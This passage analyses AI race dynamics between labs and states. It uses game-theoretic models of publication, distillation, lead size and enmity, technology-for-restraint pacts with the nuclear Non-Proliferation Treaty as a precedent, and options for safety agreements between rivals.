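If followers catch up within months, being first is worth less, so labs should be less eager to get there. But whether a lab has reason to hurry depends on how its rivals catch up.

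Suppose a model earns its developer an extra $100 million a month until a rival matches it. If the rival learns from the released product and takes four months to match it, the developer earns an extra $400 million whether it releases in March or April. An extra month of safety testing delays that income but doesn't reduce it. If the rival is developing the same thing independently and will finish in July, waiting from March until April reduces the total from $400 million to $300 million.

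Distillation therefore gives a lab less reason to rush a release than parallel research does, and parallel research is probably the greater pressure among frontier labs. Cloutier and colleagues found that these labs' average interval between releases fell from 213 days in the early era of language models to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agent era. Short leads may have made labs hurry, but frequent releases also shorten leads, so the figures can't show which caused the other.

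The calming effect also applies only to releasing a model, and a lab can use a model without releasing it. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to speed up their research by running more of the best AI than their competitors can. A lab that fears distillation and wants to stay ahead has good reason to keep its strongest model inside the company, where followers can't learn from it. The race would then continue, but outsiders couldn't see how large the lead had become and would have fewer chances to test the models.

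Leakage of knowledge has so far led governments to tighten control of hardware. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines export controls but also makes them more necessary, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The US government announced further limits on China's access to such chips on 16 November 2026, two days before Trump and Xi were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen.

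## Whether sharing slows a race or tightens it

Distillation and staff moves shorten a leading lab's head start without its consent. Labs could also shorten it deliberately by publishing their findings. Bostrom argues that openness about code and science would leave the front-runner with less time to spend on safety. By contrast, Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if every lab published every finding at once, no lab could get ahead, so all would slow down.

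Both expect publication to narrow leads. They disagree about what labs do when nobody has much of a lead.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

An older model makes Bostrom's worry precise. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

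score = *c* − *s*

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 a rival's success is as good as its own, and at *e* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best given what the others choose. Suppose nobody knows even their own capability, perhaps because nobody knows which line of research will work. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But one time in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, it would have won anyway and has now added *ε* to the risk for nothing. The two effects balance at:

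*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. The leader always wins, and it chooses just enough safety that the runner-up has no reason to cut corners to overtake it:

*s* = *Δ*/*e*

This is again capped at 1. The table gives the risk of disaster from the model's formulas when *μ* = 2.

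| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Higher enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take large risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

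Risk is lowest throughout the table when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the parameter values. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42% if each team knows both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

### How openness could tighten the race

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If publication cuts its lead to 0.2, the risk doubles to 80%.

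Bostrom describes two things a lab can do for safety only if it is well ahead of its competitors. The first is to pause. If making an AI system controllable takes six months of work that can start only when the rest of the system is finished, a lab with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but a lab with a two-month lead can't. The second is to accept a handicap. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a lab can use the safe one and keep its lead only while no competitor is close.

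Openness also increases the number of labs near the frontier, because labs that share algorithms and code differ mainly in their chips and data. If each lab has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two labs and 65% with ten.

Bostrom is less worried about openness speeding up research in general. He thinks one lab's decision to publish more would probably speed progress a little, while a rule forcing every lab to publish could speed or slow it, because the rule might reduce spending on research. But he points out that safety research is already fairly open, so extra openness might help capability research more than safety research.

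Sharing also has benefits. Outside researchers could test the most advanced systems and notice dangers the developer had missed. Bostrom suspects that developers deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because capability is easier to measure. Labs also have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even when a rival builds it first.

In the model, that last benefit is a fall in enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce it. But the leader's safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, *Δ*/*e*, so sharing that halves the lead must also halve enmity to keep the risk unchanged. In the example where the lead fell from 0.6 to 0.2, enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.33.

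A lab might avoid this problem by being open now and secretive later. Findings published many years before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing them early would do little to reduce the lab's lead at that stage. But Bostrom notes that a lab that can close whenever it likes has not really committed itself to sharing, so its rivals have less reason to relax.

### How full publication could slow labs down

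Gan models three labs that each decide how much of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control its AI. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to a lab that arrives early.

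Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay at every lab would reduce the total hazard. If there are *N* equally advanced labs and only one of them takes the extra month, three things happen to that lab:

- The hazard falls by *V*/*N*, because the lab runs only one of the *N* frontiers.
- It waits a month longer for its payoff, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of the prize falls by about *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*), where *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. As a share of everything the lab expects to earn, this costs *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value.

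The lab accepts the delay if the first amount is at least as large as the other two together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, so the lab slows down only if a month's delay cuts cumulative hazard, *H*, by at least 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so if it starts at 75%, this cut lowers it to about 73%.

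Now suppose every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, so that they all work from one shared frontier. A lab that slows down delays everyone's arrival equally and keeps its one-in-three chance of the prize. The prize term therefore disappears. The lab supplies one-third of the research, so its slowdown affects the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r*/*N*, or *V* ≥ *r*

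The hurdle is now 0.25% a month. The labs would use the same hurdle under what Gan calls coordination, where they choose one pace together to maximise their joint payoff.

| | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race and keep findings secret | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Findings stay secret, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
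| Labs publish everything at once | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The middle row suggests that competition for the prize causes most of the added risk, but its share depends partly on which of the two problems is removed first. Labs race this fast only when both problems are present. If they still competed for the prize but each counted the full hazard it caused, the risk would fall only to 33%.

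At 0.06% of compute, capability research has almost stopped. The takeoff still ends within six years because Gan assumes each lab's compute doubles every six months.

### How much depends on the assumed danger

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then set *κ* so that this would be their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be if labs raced this fast, but it can't show that the prize makes them do so.

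Gan also reports a case in which racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe. In that case, a racing lab accepts a month's delay to cut the hazard by 1.7%. Full publication lowers the risk of catastrophe to 3.8%. Labs would spend 0.72% of their compute on capability research, and the takeoff would last about 48 months by Gan's formula.

The slowdown shrinks further as the assumed danger falls. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median risk estimates are 5% to 10%. At 5%, a month's delay reduces the hazard so little that a coordinated takeoff would last only about 22 months, if the rest of the model stays the same. In the extreme case where safety knowledge doesn't accumulate, delay only prolongs exposure to the danger, and labs have no safety reason to slow down however much they publish.

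### Why the two answers differ

Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Gan assumes the racing labs are level, so there is no lead for publication to destroy. Bostrom considers a front-runner that might use its lead well. Publication can shorten the lead only slightly when labs are already within a few months of each other, but it could shorten it a great deal when a careful lab is a year ahead.

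Even a short publication lag can also restore the contest. In Gan's racing case, progress accelerates, so labs need about 15 months for the first half of the capability gains and only three for the second. Three-quarters of the hazard falls in that second half. If labs published everything three months late, the second half would still be secret when the first lab finished. Open models have recently taken five or six months to match the leading labs' new methods for agents, so a three-month lag would be short by current standards.

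Some research would also stay private, because the labs would again face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Gan shows how labs behave once they all publish, but not why they would keep publishing.

When research is shared openly, many more groups have a realistic chance of winning by keeping one finding private, as a simple model of Bostrom's illustrates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large group has a 50% chance of finding any particular key idea in time and a small group has a 10% chance. If building the AI takes five ideas and all research is secret, the large group is 3,125 (5⁵) times as likely as the small one to find them all. If four of the ideas are public, it is only five times as likely to find the last one.

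Foreign rivals create a similar problem. If American labs publish everything, a Chinese lab can read their work and publish nothing. The American labs would stop competing for a lead over each other, but they would have helped a competitor outside the arrangement. Gan acknowledges this problem but leaves it out of the model. Enmity may also be higher between countries. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader with an enmity of 0.2 toward its closest rival can maintain full safety with a lead of 0.2, while a leader with an enmity of 1 needs a lead of 1.

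How much these effects matter depends on who can use a short lead. At Gan's value of *κ*, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of 33%, and one that is three months ahead wins about 39% of the time. That may be about right for a market in which customers can switch to a later model. A government that could use a three-month lead to win a war would value it much more. In Gan's model, doubling *κ* leads labs to spend 95% of their compute on research and raises the risk to 81%, while halving *κ* reduces research to 8% of compute and the risk to 49%.

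Gan's answer is therefore more convincing for companies that mainly want revenue, if they publish almost everything almost immediately. Bostrom's is more convincing when a competitor could turn a brief lead into lasting power, or when releases are late or partial, and today's are both.

### Who would pay for the research?

Gan's largest omission is the incentive to pay for research. In the model, a lab's compute grows at the same rate however much it earns, and revenue from customers during the takeoff doesn't count toward its payoff. Real labs have to recover what they spend. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and its results, once public, would earn each of three labs $6 billion. The project is worth $18 billion to the industry, but no lab would pay $10 billion to earn $6 billion. Full publication would discourage this project even if it were perfectly safe.

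Labs might therefore slow down more than Gan predicts, and for a worse reason. They could also have less money for safety research. Arrow's dilemma applies here too, because the head start that lets an originator earn back its costs also gives labs a reason to race.

Publication could also speed up the race in a way that another of Gan's simplifications leaves out. Gan measures the labs' pooled research by the average of what they put in, so three labs that share everything progress no faster than one. In practice, they would avoid duplicating each other's work. If their compute added up perfectly and each lab still spent half of its compute on research, Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about 12.5 months instead of 18. In the model, labs would cut their research to compensate, but labs that felt they couldn't, for example because of a foreign competitor, would reach the dangerous stage sooner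 and with less safety knowledge.

### When a follower's catching up lowers risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a smaller lead sometimes leaves more room for safety, unlike in the cases discussed so far. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology, and their knowledge of it grows partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait and learn more or use the technology immediately. If it uses the technology, it can choose a more capable version, which improves its chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt the two states alike.

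Whether a follower's catching up is dangerous depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the follower is:

| | Follower is far behind | Follower is fairly close |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate enmity** | Catching up raises the risk | Catching up raises the risk |
| **High enmity** | Catching up raises the risk | Catching up lowers the risk |

Stafford and colleagues compare competing states to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up. Two runners who are level can each hope to win honestly and have a lot to lose if caught cheating. A runner who is a little behind and desperate to win is the most tempted to cheat. A state in that position may use a technology before it is safe, and the leader may take more risks in response.

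Armstrong and colleagues don't get this result because their leader always wins when all capabilities are public, so the runner-up has nothing to gain from a gamble. In the newer model, the follower can win by luck, which gives it a reason to try. Helping a hostile follower that is already close could therefore make both sides safer, but helping one that has given up could bring it back into the race. A government seems unlikely to give technology to a bitter rival for nothing, though it might do so in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses this kind of exchange.

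Better safety methods can also backfire. Suppose a state uses a modest version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster because the most powerful version has a 30% risk. If a shared safety method cuts the 30% to 15%, the state may switch to the powerful version, tripling its risk from 5% to 15%. If the method cuts it to 4%, the state can switch and still be safer than before. Bostrom regards openness about safety techniques as almost purely good, but Stafford and colleagues' result suggests an exception for improvements that make a dangerous technology tempting without making it safe. They find that the exception matters less between very hostile states, because they are already willing to use dangerous versions.

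### Is it safer to know a rival's progress?

A lab can reveal how capable its models are without revealing how it built them. This openness transfers little capability to rivals, but it can still change how they behave.

Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge often makes a race more dangerous. In their model, though, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. With two states, the chance that the one with the higher score wins is:

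probability = 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 98% at *m* = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut corners on safety. The danger from close races outweighs the benefit of less competition elsewhere only when the race is highly decisive. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m*, which measures decisiveness, reaches about 6.

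Two Cold War episodes illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, it had 40. More openness could have prevented some of that rush. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed a close race, and the United States sped up its own delayed programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

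The same model suggests that it matters how many organisations run a dangerous technology themselves. In the basic version, only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's safety matters just as much, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. With an enmity of 0.9, and when neither state knows its own capability, each then cuts its safety effort by 45%, unless it had enough in reserve to stay at full safety. Published weights or detailed methods could have a similar effect by letting a lab that lost the race run risky systems too.

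In both of these models, states choose their safety level once. Knowing a rival's position helps them decide how much safety to give up, but they can't respond later to what the rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster becomes possible once either firm's capability exceeds the safety level. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at rate *β*.

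| Effective hazard of racing | What the firms can sustain from a level start |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not a policy of always racing |

Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Business stealing, *β*, lowers the first cutoff because part of each firm's gain cancels the other's when both advance together, so they give up less by slowing down together. Starting early matters too, because a leader far beyond what is safe may keep racing rather than wait for safety to catch up.

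Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys an AI model. A firm can then race secretly and build a lead before its rival responds. With the same constant hazard of 0.9 and discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 under the model's formula. Secret racing is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once and 0.42 if it never does. Pacing stops being sustainable when the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of the model's time. Above the upper cutoff, the lag no longer matters because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even in secret.

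Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. This reverses Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because a firm has more reason to hold back when its rival can see that it is doing so and respond if it no longer does. Trust still matters even when firms can see immediately that a rival has stopped, as a related model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes. In that model, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small when each is fairly confident that the other is rational.

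Revealing internal progress would let labs keep their methods and much of the income that pays for research, so it avoids the main drawback of full publication. It could still set off a scramble if the labs turned out to be nearly level and a small lead would decide the contest. Holding back the strongest models to guard against distillation works against labs that want to pace themselves, because it lengthens the lag before rivals see each other's progress.

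## When a leader can trade technology for a rival's restraint

A leader can give a follower technology in exchange for the follower stopping its research, while the leader continues its own. This differs from an agreement to pace, under which both firms keep researching but more slowly. Nonrival goods suit such a trade because the leader can share a discovery and still use it, which it couldn't do with chips.

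Stafford and Trager work out when such an exchange benefits both sides and when both will honour it without a court to enforce it. Their paper is a preliminary draft from 2022, listed among the Centre for the Governance of AI's publications.

### How the pact works

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and one of them starts ahead. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
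2. A state that does research makes a discovery with a fixed probability. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. Each discovery at the frontier has a small chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how far away it is.
4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead decides how much knowledge to share.

An ordinary discovery is worth a fixed amount each period. If only one state has it, that state gets the full amount, and if both have it, each gets half. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a prize, and the other suffers a loss, in every later period.

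Under the pact, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the follower stays the same number of discoveries behind. If the follower does any research, or the leader fails to share, both race from then on.

Sharing an old discovery creates no value by itself in this model, because the follower gains exactly what the leader loses. The pact creates value because one research programme can serve both states. The follower saves the cost of its own research, and both states suffer fewer failures, since the leader shares only what it has already tested. On average, the follower's knowledge grows about as fast as it would in a race, but the follower gives up its chance of arriving first.

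### An example with a narrow range

In Stafford and Trager's main example, the discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now. A state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period. The winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. One state's research causes each state an expected harm of 0.25 per period.

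The table applies the model's payoffs to these numbers. The two "gain" columns compare the present value of keeping the pact with that of breaking it.

| Gap in discoveries | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from the pact | Leader's gain from the pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 | Follower breaks the pact |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | Both keep it |
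| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | Leader breaks it |

At a gap of one, the follower has a better than one-in-three chance of winning and won't give that up in exchange for free technology. At a gap of three, the leader is too safe to need a deal and breaks the pact. By withholding a discovery, it keeps an extra 0.45 a period, worth 9 in total. Withholding exposes the leader to the follower's failures and the risk of losing the race, but it also puts the leader four discoveries ahead, where the follower's chance of winning is only 12%. The leader also breaks the pact at any larger gap.

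Even at a gap of two, the follower doesn't get a good deal. It accepts certain defeat in the race for transformative AI because, if it kept competing, it would probably lose anyway, and would also pay for research and suffer more failures.

This pact is easier to reach when the stakes are high. If the loser lost 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because losing would no longer be bad enough to justify sharing technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes that states have more reason to cooperate when the winner's advantage is smaller, but it considers a moratorium, in which nobody gets the prize. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader still gets the prize, so it is willing to give more to secure a bigger one.

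A leader could widen the range by convincing the follower that it would not exploit its victory. If the follower expected to lose only 1 a period while the leader still feared losing 4, both would keep the pact at a gap of one as well as two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that the United States would find it hard to make such a promise credible if adversaries were very confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them, but easier if they were unsure.

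### When a large lead is enough

Whether the gap has to fall in a middle range depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. Keeping the example's other numbers and changing only this value gives four cases:

| Value of an ordinary discovery per period | What can prevent a race |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.33 | A large gap, because a distant follower gives up even if the leader shares nothing |
| About 0.33 to 0.5 | A large gap, because the leader will share however far ahead it is, to avoid the follower's failures |
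| About 0.5 to 1.03 | A gap that is neither too small nor too large |
| Above about 1.03 | Nothing, because at every gap at least one side prefers to race |

Stafford and Trager call the case in the third row the Goldilocks effect. Their conditions for it are that ordinary discoveries have moderate value, discoveries come often, any one discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and winning matters a great deal. They established these conditions partly by proof and partly by computation.

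Nobody has measured these values for AI. But ordinary advances already bring in a lot of revenue, which suggests that frontier developers are closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. If so, a follower won't stop just because it is far behind, and a deal may be possible only while the follower is still a threat.

### Why money can fail where technology works

Suppose the leader pays the follower in money instead. The follower stops research as before, but its knowledge now stays the same while the leader's grows. After ten periods, a gap of two would widen to about six. The follower would then have only about a 6% chance of winning a race, so the leader would have little reason to keep paying.

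The follower can foresee this, so it would rather resume research while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier. If both reason backwards in this way, they may never make the deal at all. A single large payment at the start doesn't solve the problem, because the follower can take the money and race anyway.

Shared technology avoids this by keeping the follower close enough that it can always threaten to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. Money does work for some parameter values in the model, including some for which technology doesn't, but it tends to fail when discoveries are frequent and the breakthrough is probably far off.

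Neither side needs to see everything the other does. If the follower can research in secret, the pact can still hold when the breakthrough is distant or failures are costly. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck might leave it with nothing to share, and the follower couldn't tell this from cheating.

### The nuclear treaty as a precedent

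The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons contains a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return got a right to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they are not building bombs and helps them run civilian programmes safely.

The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other states, including some that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty now promises "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes.

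Stafford and Trager think the treaty fits their middle range. Some states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough from one to value help with nuclear energy. Dane Swango, who studied the negotiations, rejects this account because the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty and also helped some states outside it. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers did make their help conditional on recipients joining nonproliferation agreements.

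Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although a 2004 UN report counted at least 40 with the industry and science to build them fairly quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many of the states that could have built weapons also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

Civilian help may even have made things worse. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that states that received it were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help was apparently harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. A Council on Foreign Relations post gives Iran as an example. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in a research reactor that the United States had supplied for civilian use.

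Miller (2017) replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* by counting the states that had built or started to build nuclear power plants.

| Group of states | Number |
|---|---|
| Had a nuclear energy programme but never pursued weapons, 1945–2009 | 28 |
| Pursued weapons, 1954–2009 | 17 |
| Of those 17, had an energy programme first | 5 |
| Of those 5, had a working power reactor first | 1 (Argentina) |

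Scholars disagree about whether even Argentina wanted a bomb. Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also draws the attention of inspectors and intelligence agencies and makes sanctions more painful. Iraq, Israel and North Korea made substantial progress towards a bomb in secret without an energy programme.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they count different things. Research reactors and training can give a state much of the knowledge it needs to build a bomb, while a power industry gives it something to lose if it pursues one. States that already want a bomb may also seek more civilian help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is.

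Miller's argument about sanctions depends largely on a rival good, reactor fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. If a supplier stops deliveries, the customer's reactors will eventually run out of fuel. A training method never runs out, so a leader can punish cheating only by withholding its next discovery. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence for trading knowledge than it first appears.

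### What changes when the technology is AI

A supplier of nuclear technology can draw a fairly clear line between power stations and the plants that make their fuel. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without owning those plants, which could also produce material for a bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a 2009 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates required the Emirates to give up making nuclear fuel, and a later agreement with Taiwan did the same.

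General AI models are harder to divide. The same model that helps hospital staff find and fix faults in their software can also help an attacker find them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a leader might share AI without the capabilities most relevant to national security. But they expect this to be difficult and warn that what remained might not be very useful.

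Stafford and Trager's pact avoids part of the problem because it divides knowledge by age rather than by danger. The leader could share all its research up to a certain date. But their model assumes that shared technology causes no failures when the follower uses it, and an AI model that is safe when one country uses it may not be safe when another does. In the main example, at a gap of two, an expected harm of about 0.07 a period from the shared technology would be enough to cancel the leader's small gain from the pact. That is less than a third of the harm that the follower's own research would have caused.

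*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) gives another reason for doubt. In its model, countries divide their resources between production and weapons, and a leader may refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. This result is relevant here because AI is among the most general-purpose technologies.

The leader also can't take back what it has shared. Dennis and colleagues point out that once AI capabilities have spread widely, restricting or recalling them can become practically impossible. In Stafford and Trager's model this permanence is useful, because it keeps the follower close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. The leader's threat to stop sharing also has some force, because AI methods go out of date quickly. But that threat doesn't help if the leader has already handed over a model that could assist in making a biological weapon.

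Rivals also copy AI without permission, for example by distillation, which gives the leader more reason to trade and the follower less. In the main example, a discovery is worth an extra 9 to the leader if it can keep it secret forever, but only about 1.7 if the follower would copy it after four periods. The leader therefore loses less by sharing, which could make it willing to deal even when it is far ahead.

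The follower gains less. If the leader offered all its research after six months, a follower that usually catches up within four would gain little beyond lower research costs. The pact might also require the follower to stop copying. In the main example, the follower's gain of 2.2 at a gap of two is about a quarter of the value of one discovery. If keeping the pact meant missing even one discovery that it could soon have copied, the follower would do better to race.

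A leader that wants to trade technology for a follower's restraint has to offer something the follower can't copy. Its newest methods would qualify, but it most wants to keep those. Chips would qualify too, but they are rival goods, so the leader would lose the use of any it handed over, and the follower could use them for the research it had promised to stop. In the United States, private companies own most of the methods, so the government would also have to compel or pay them to share.

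### Comparing proposals to share AI's benefits

Dennis and colleagues sort proposals for sharing AI's benefits by whether they share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, it also matters whether the leader can stop sharing, and whether the follower could still return to the race if the leader stopped.

| What the leader shares | Rival? | Can the leader stop? | Could the follower still return to the race? |
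|---|---|---|---|
| Its older methods | No | Only for future methods | Yes, if it has the chips |
| Model weights | No | Only for future models | Partly, since weights reveal little about training |
| Access to a model it hosts | The computing is | Yes, at any time | Less and less as the gap grows |
| Chips | Yes | Only for future deliveries | Yes, if it has the methods |
| Cloud computing | Yes | Yes, at any time | Only with chips of its own |
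| Money | Yes | Yes | Less and less as the gap grows |

Access that the leader can cut off is safer for the leader but gives the follower the least protection. Dennis and colleagues worry that a country could come to depend on foreign AI for its public services and then be threatened with losing access unless it adopted certain policies. By then its own research might be too far behind for it to threaten anything in return.

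Promises of money have a poor record. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it. A proposal called the Windfall Clause would have AI companies make legally binding promises to donate part of any enormous future profits. OpenAI started with a similar idea, a limit on investors' returns, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it later planned to drop the limit to attract investors.

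Several proposals would create an international body to share AI or its benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project that would develop advanced AI for its members and divide the benefits among them. States otherwise left out of the race would get some influence over how the technology develops. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them. It also raises the more speculative possibility that a neutral group with good AI would make falling behind less harmful for everyone, which would reduce the reason to race.

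Another option combines rewards with penalties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal for an international organisation that would certify that states comply with safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so a state that stayed out would lose access to part of the market. This is closer to the nuclear fuel trade than to Stafford and Trager's pact, because suppliers can withhold future products from a state that breaks the rules.

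These incentives are likely to work best on states far from the frontier, which have little chance of winning the race and so give up little by staying out. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing with a competitor to raise greater political and security problems. For China or the United States, a share of the profits or access to a rival's hosted models would be poor compensation for giving up frontier research, since the rival could end either after winning.

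## Choosing what a safety agreement between rivals should share, count and check

Two labs that are nearly level are unlikely to agree that one will drop out, but they can still cooperate while both keep competing. They might exchange safety findings, report accidents, test each other's models, publish their methods, or accept the same limits on compute or speed.

| Agreement | Does the giver lose its lead? | Does the rival become more capable? | Can the other side check compliance? | Can a party withdraw? |
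|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Rarely | Sometimes | Hardly, since a lab can keep a finding quiet | Only from future sharing |
| Incident reports | Rarely, though they can embarrass it | Very little | Partly, since outsiders discover some incidents | Only from future reports |
| Tests of each other's models | Rarely | A little | Yes for released models, but not for hidden ones | Yes, by ending access |
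| Capability findings | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Only from future sharing |
| Limits on compute | The lead may stop growing | No | Fairly well for numbers of chips, less well for their use | Yes, by restarting |
| Limits on speed | The lead may stop growing | No | Only with inspectors inside the lab | Yes, by speeding up |

Rivals tend to exchange knowledge and place their limits on chips, because a lab can share a finding and still have it, while giving away chips is expensive. Limits on findings would also be hard to enforce, since nobody can count the findings a lab has or take one back after it is sent. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects that come from a few factories and draw a lot of power.

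Being able to withdraw helps when labs agree to share, because a lab that feels cheated can stop sharing. But it weakens an agreement on limits, because if one side can restart its training runs at any time, the other has to keep monitoring it.

### Exchanging safety information

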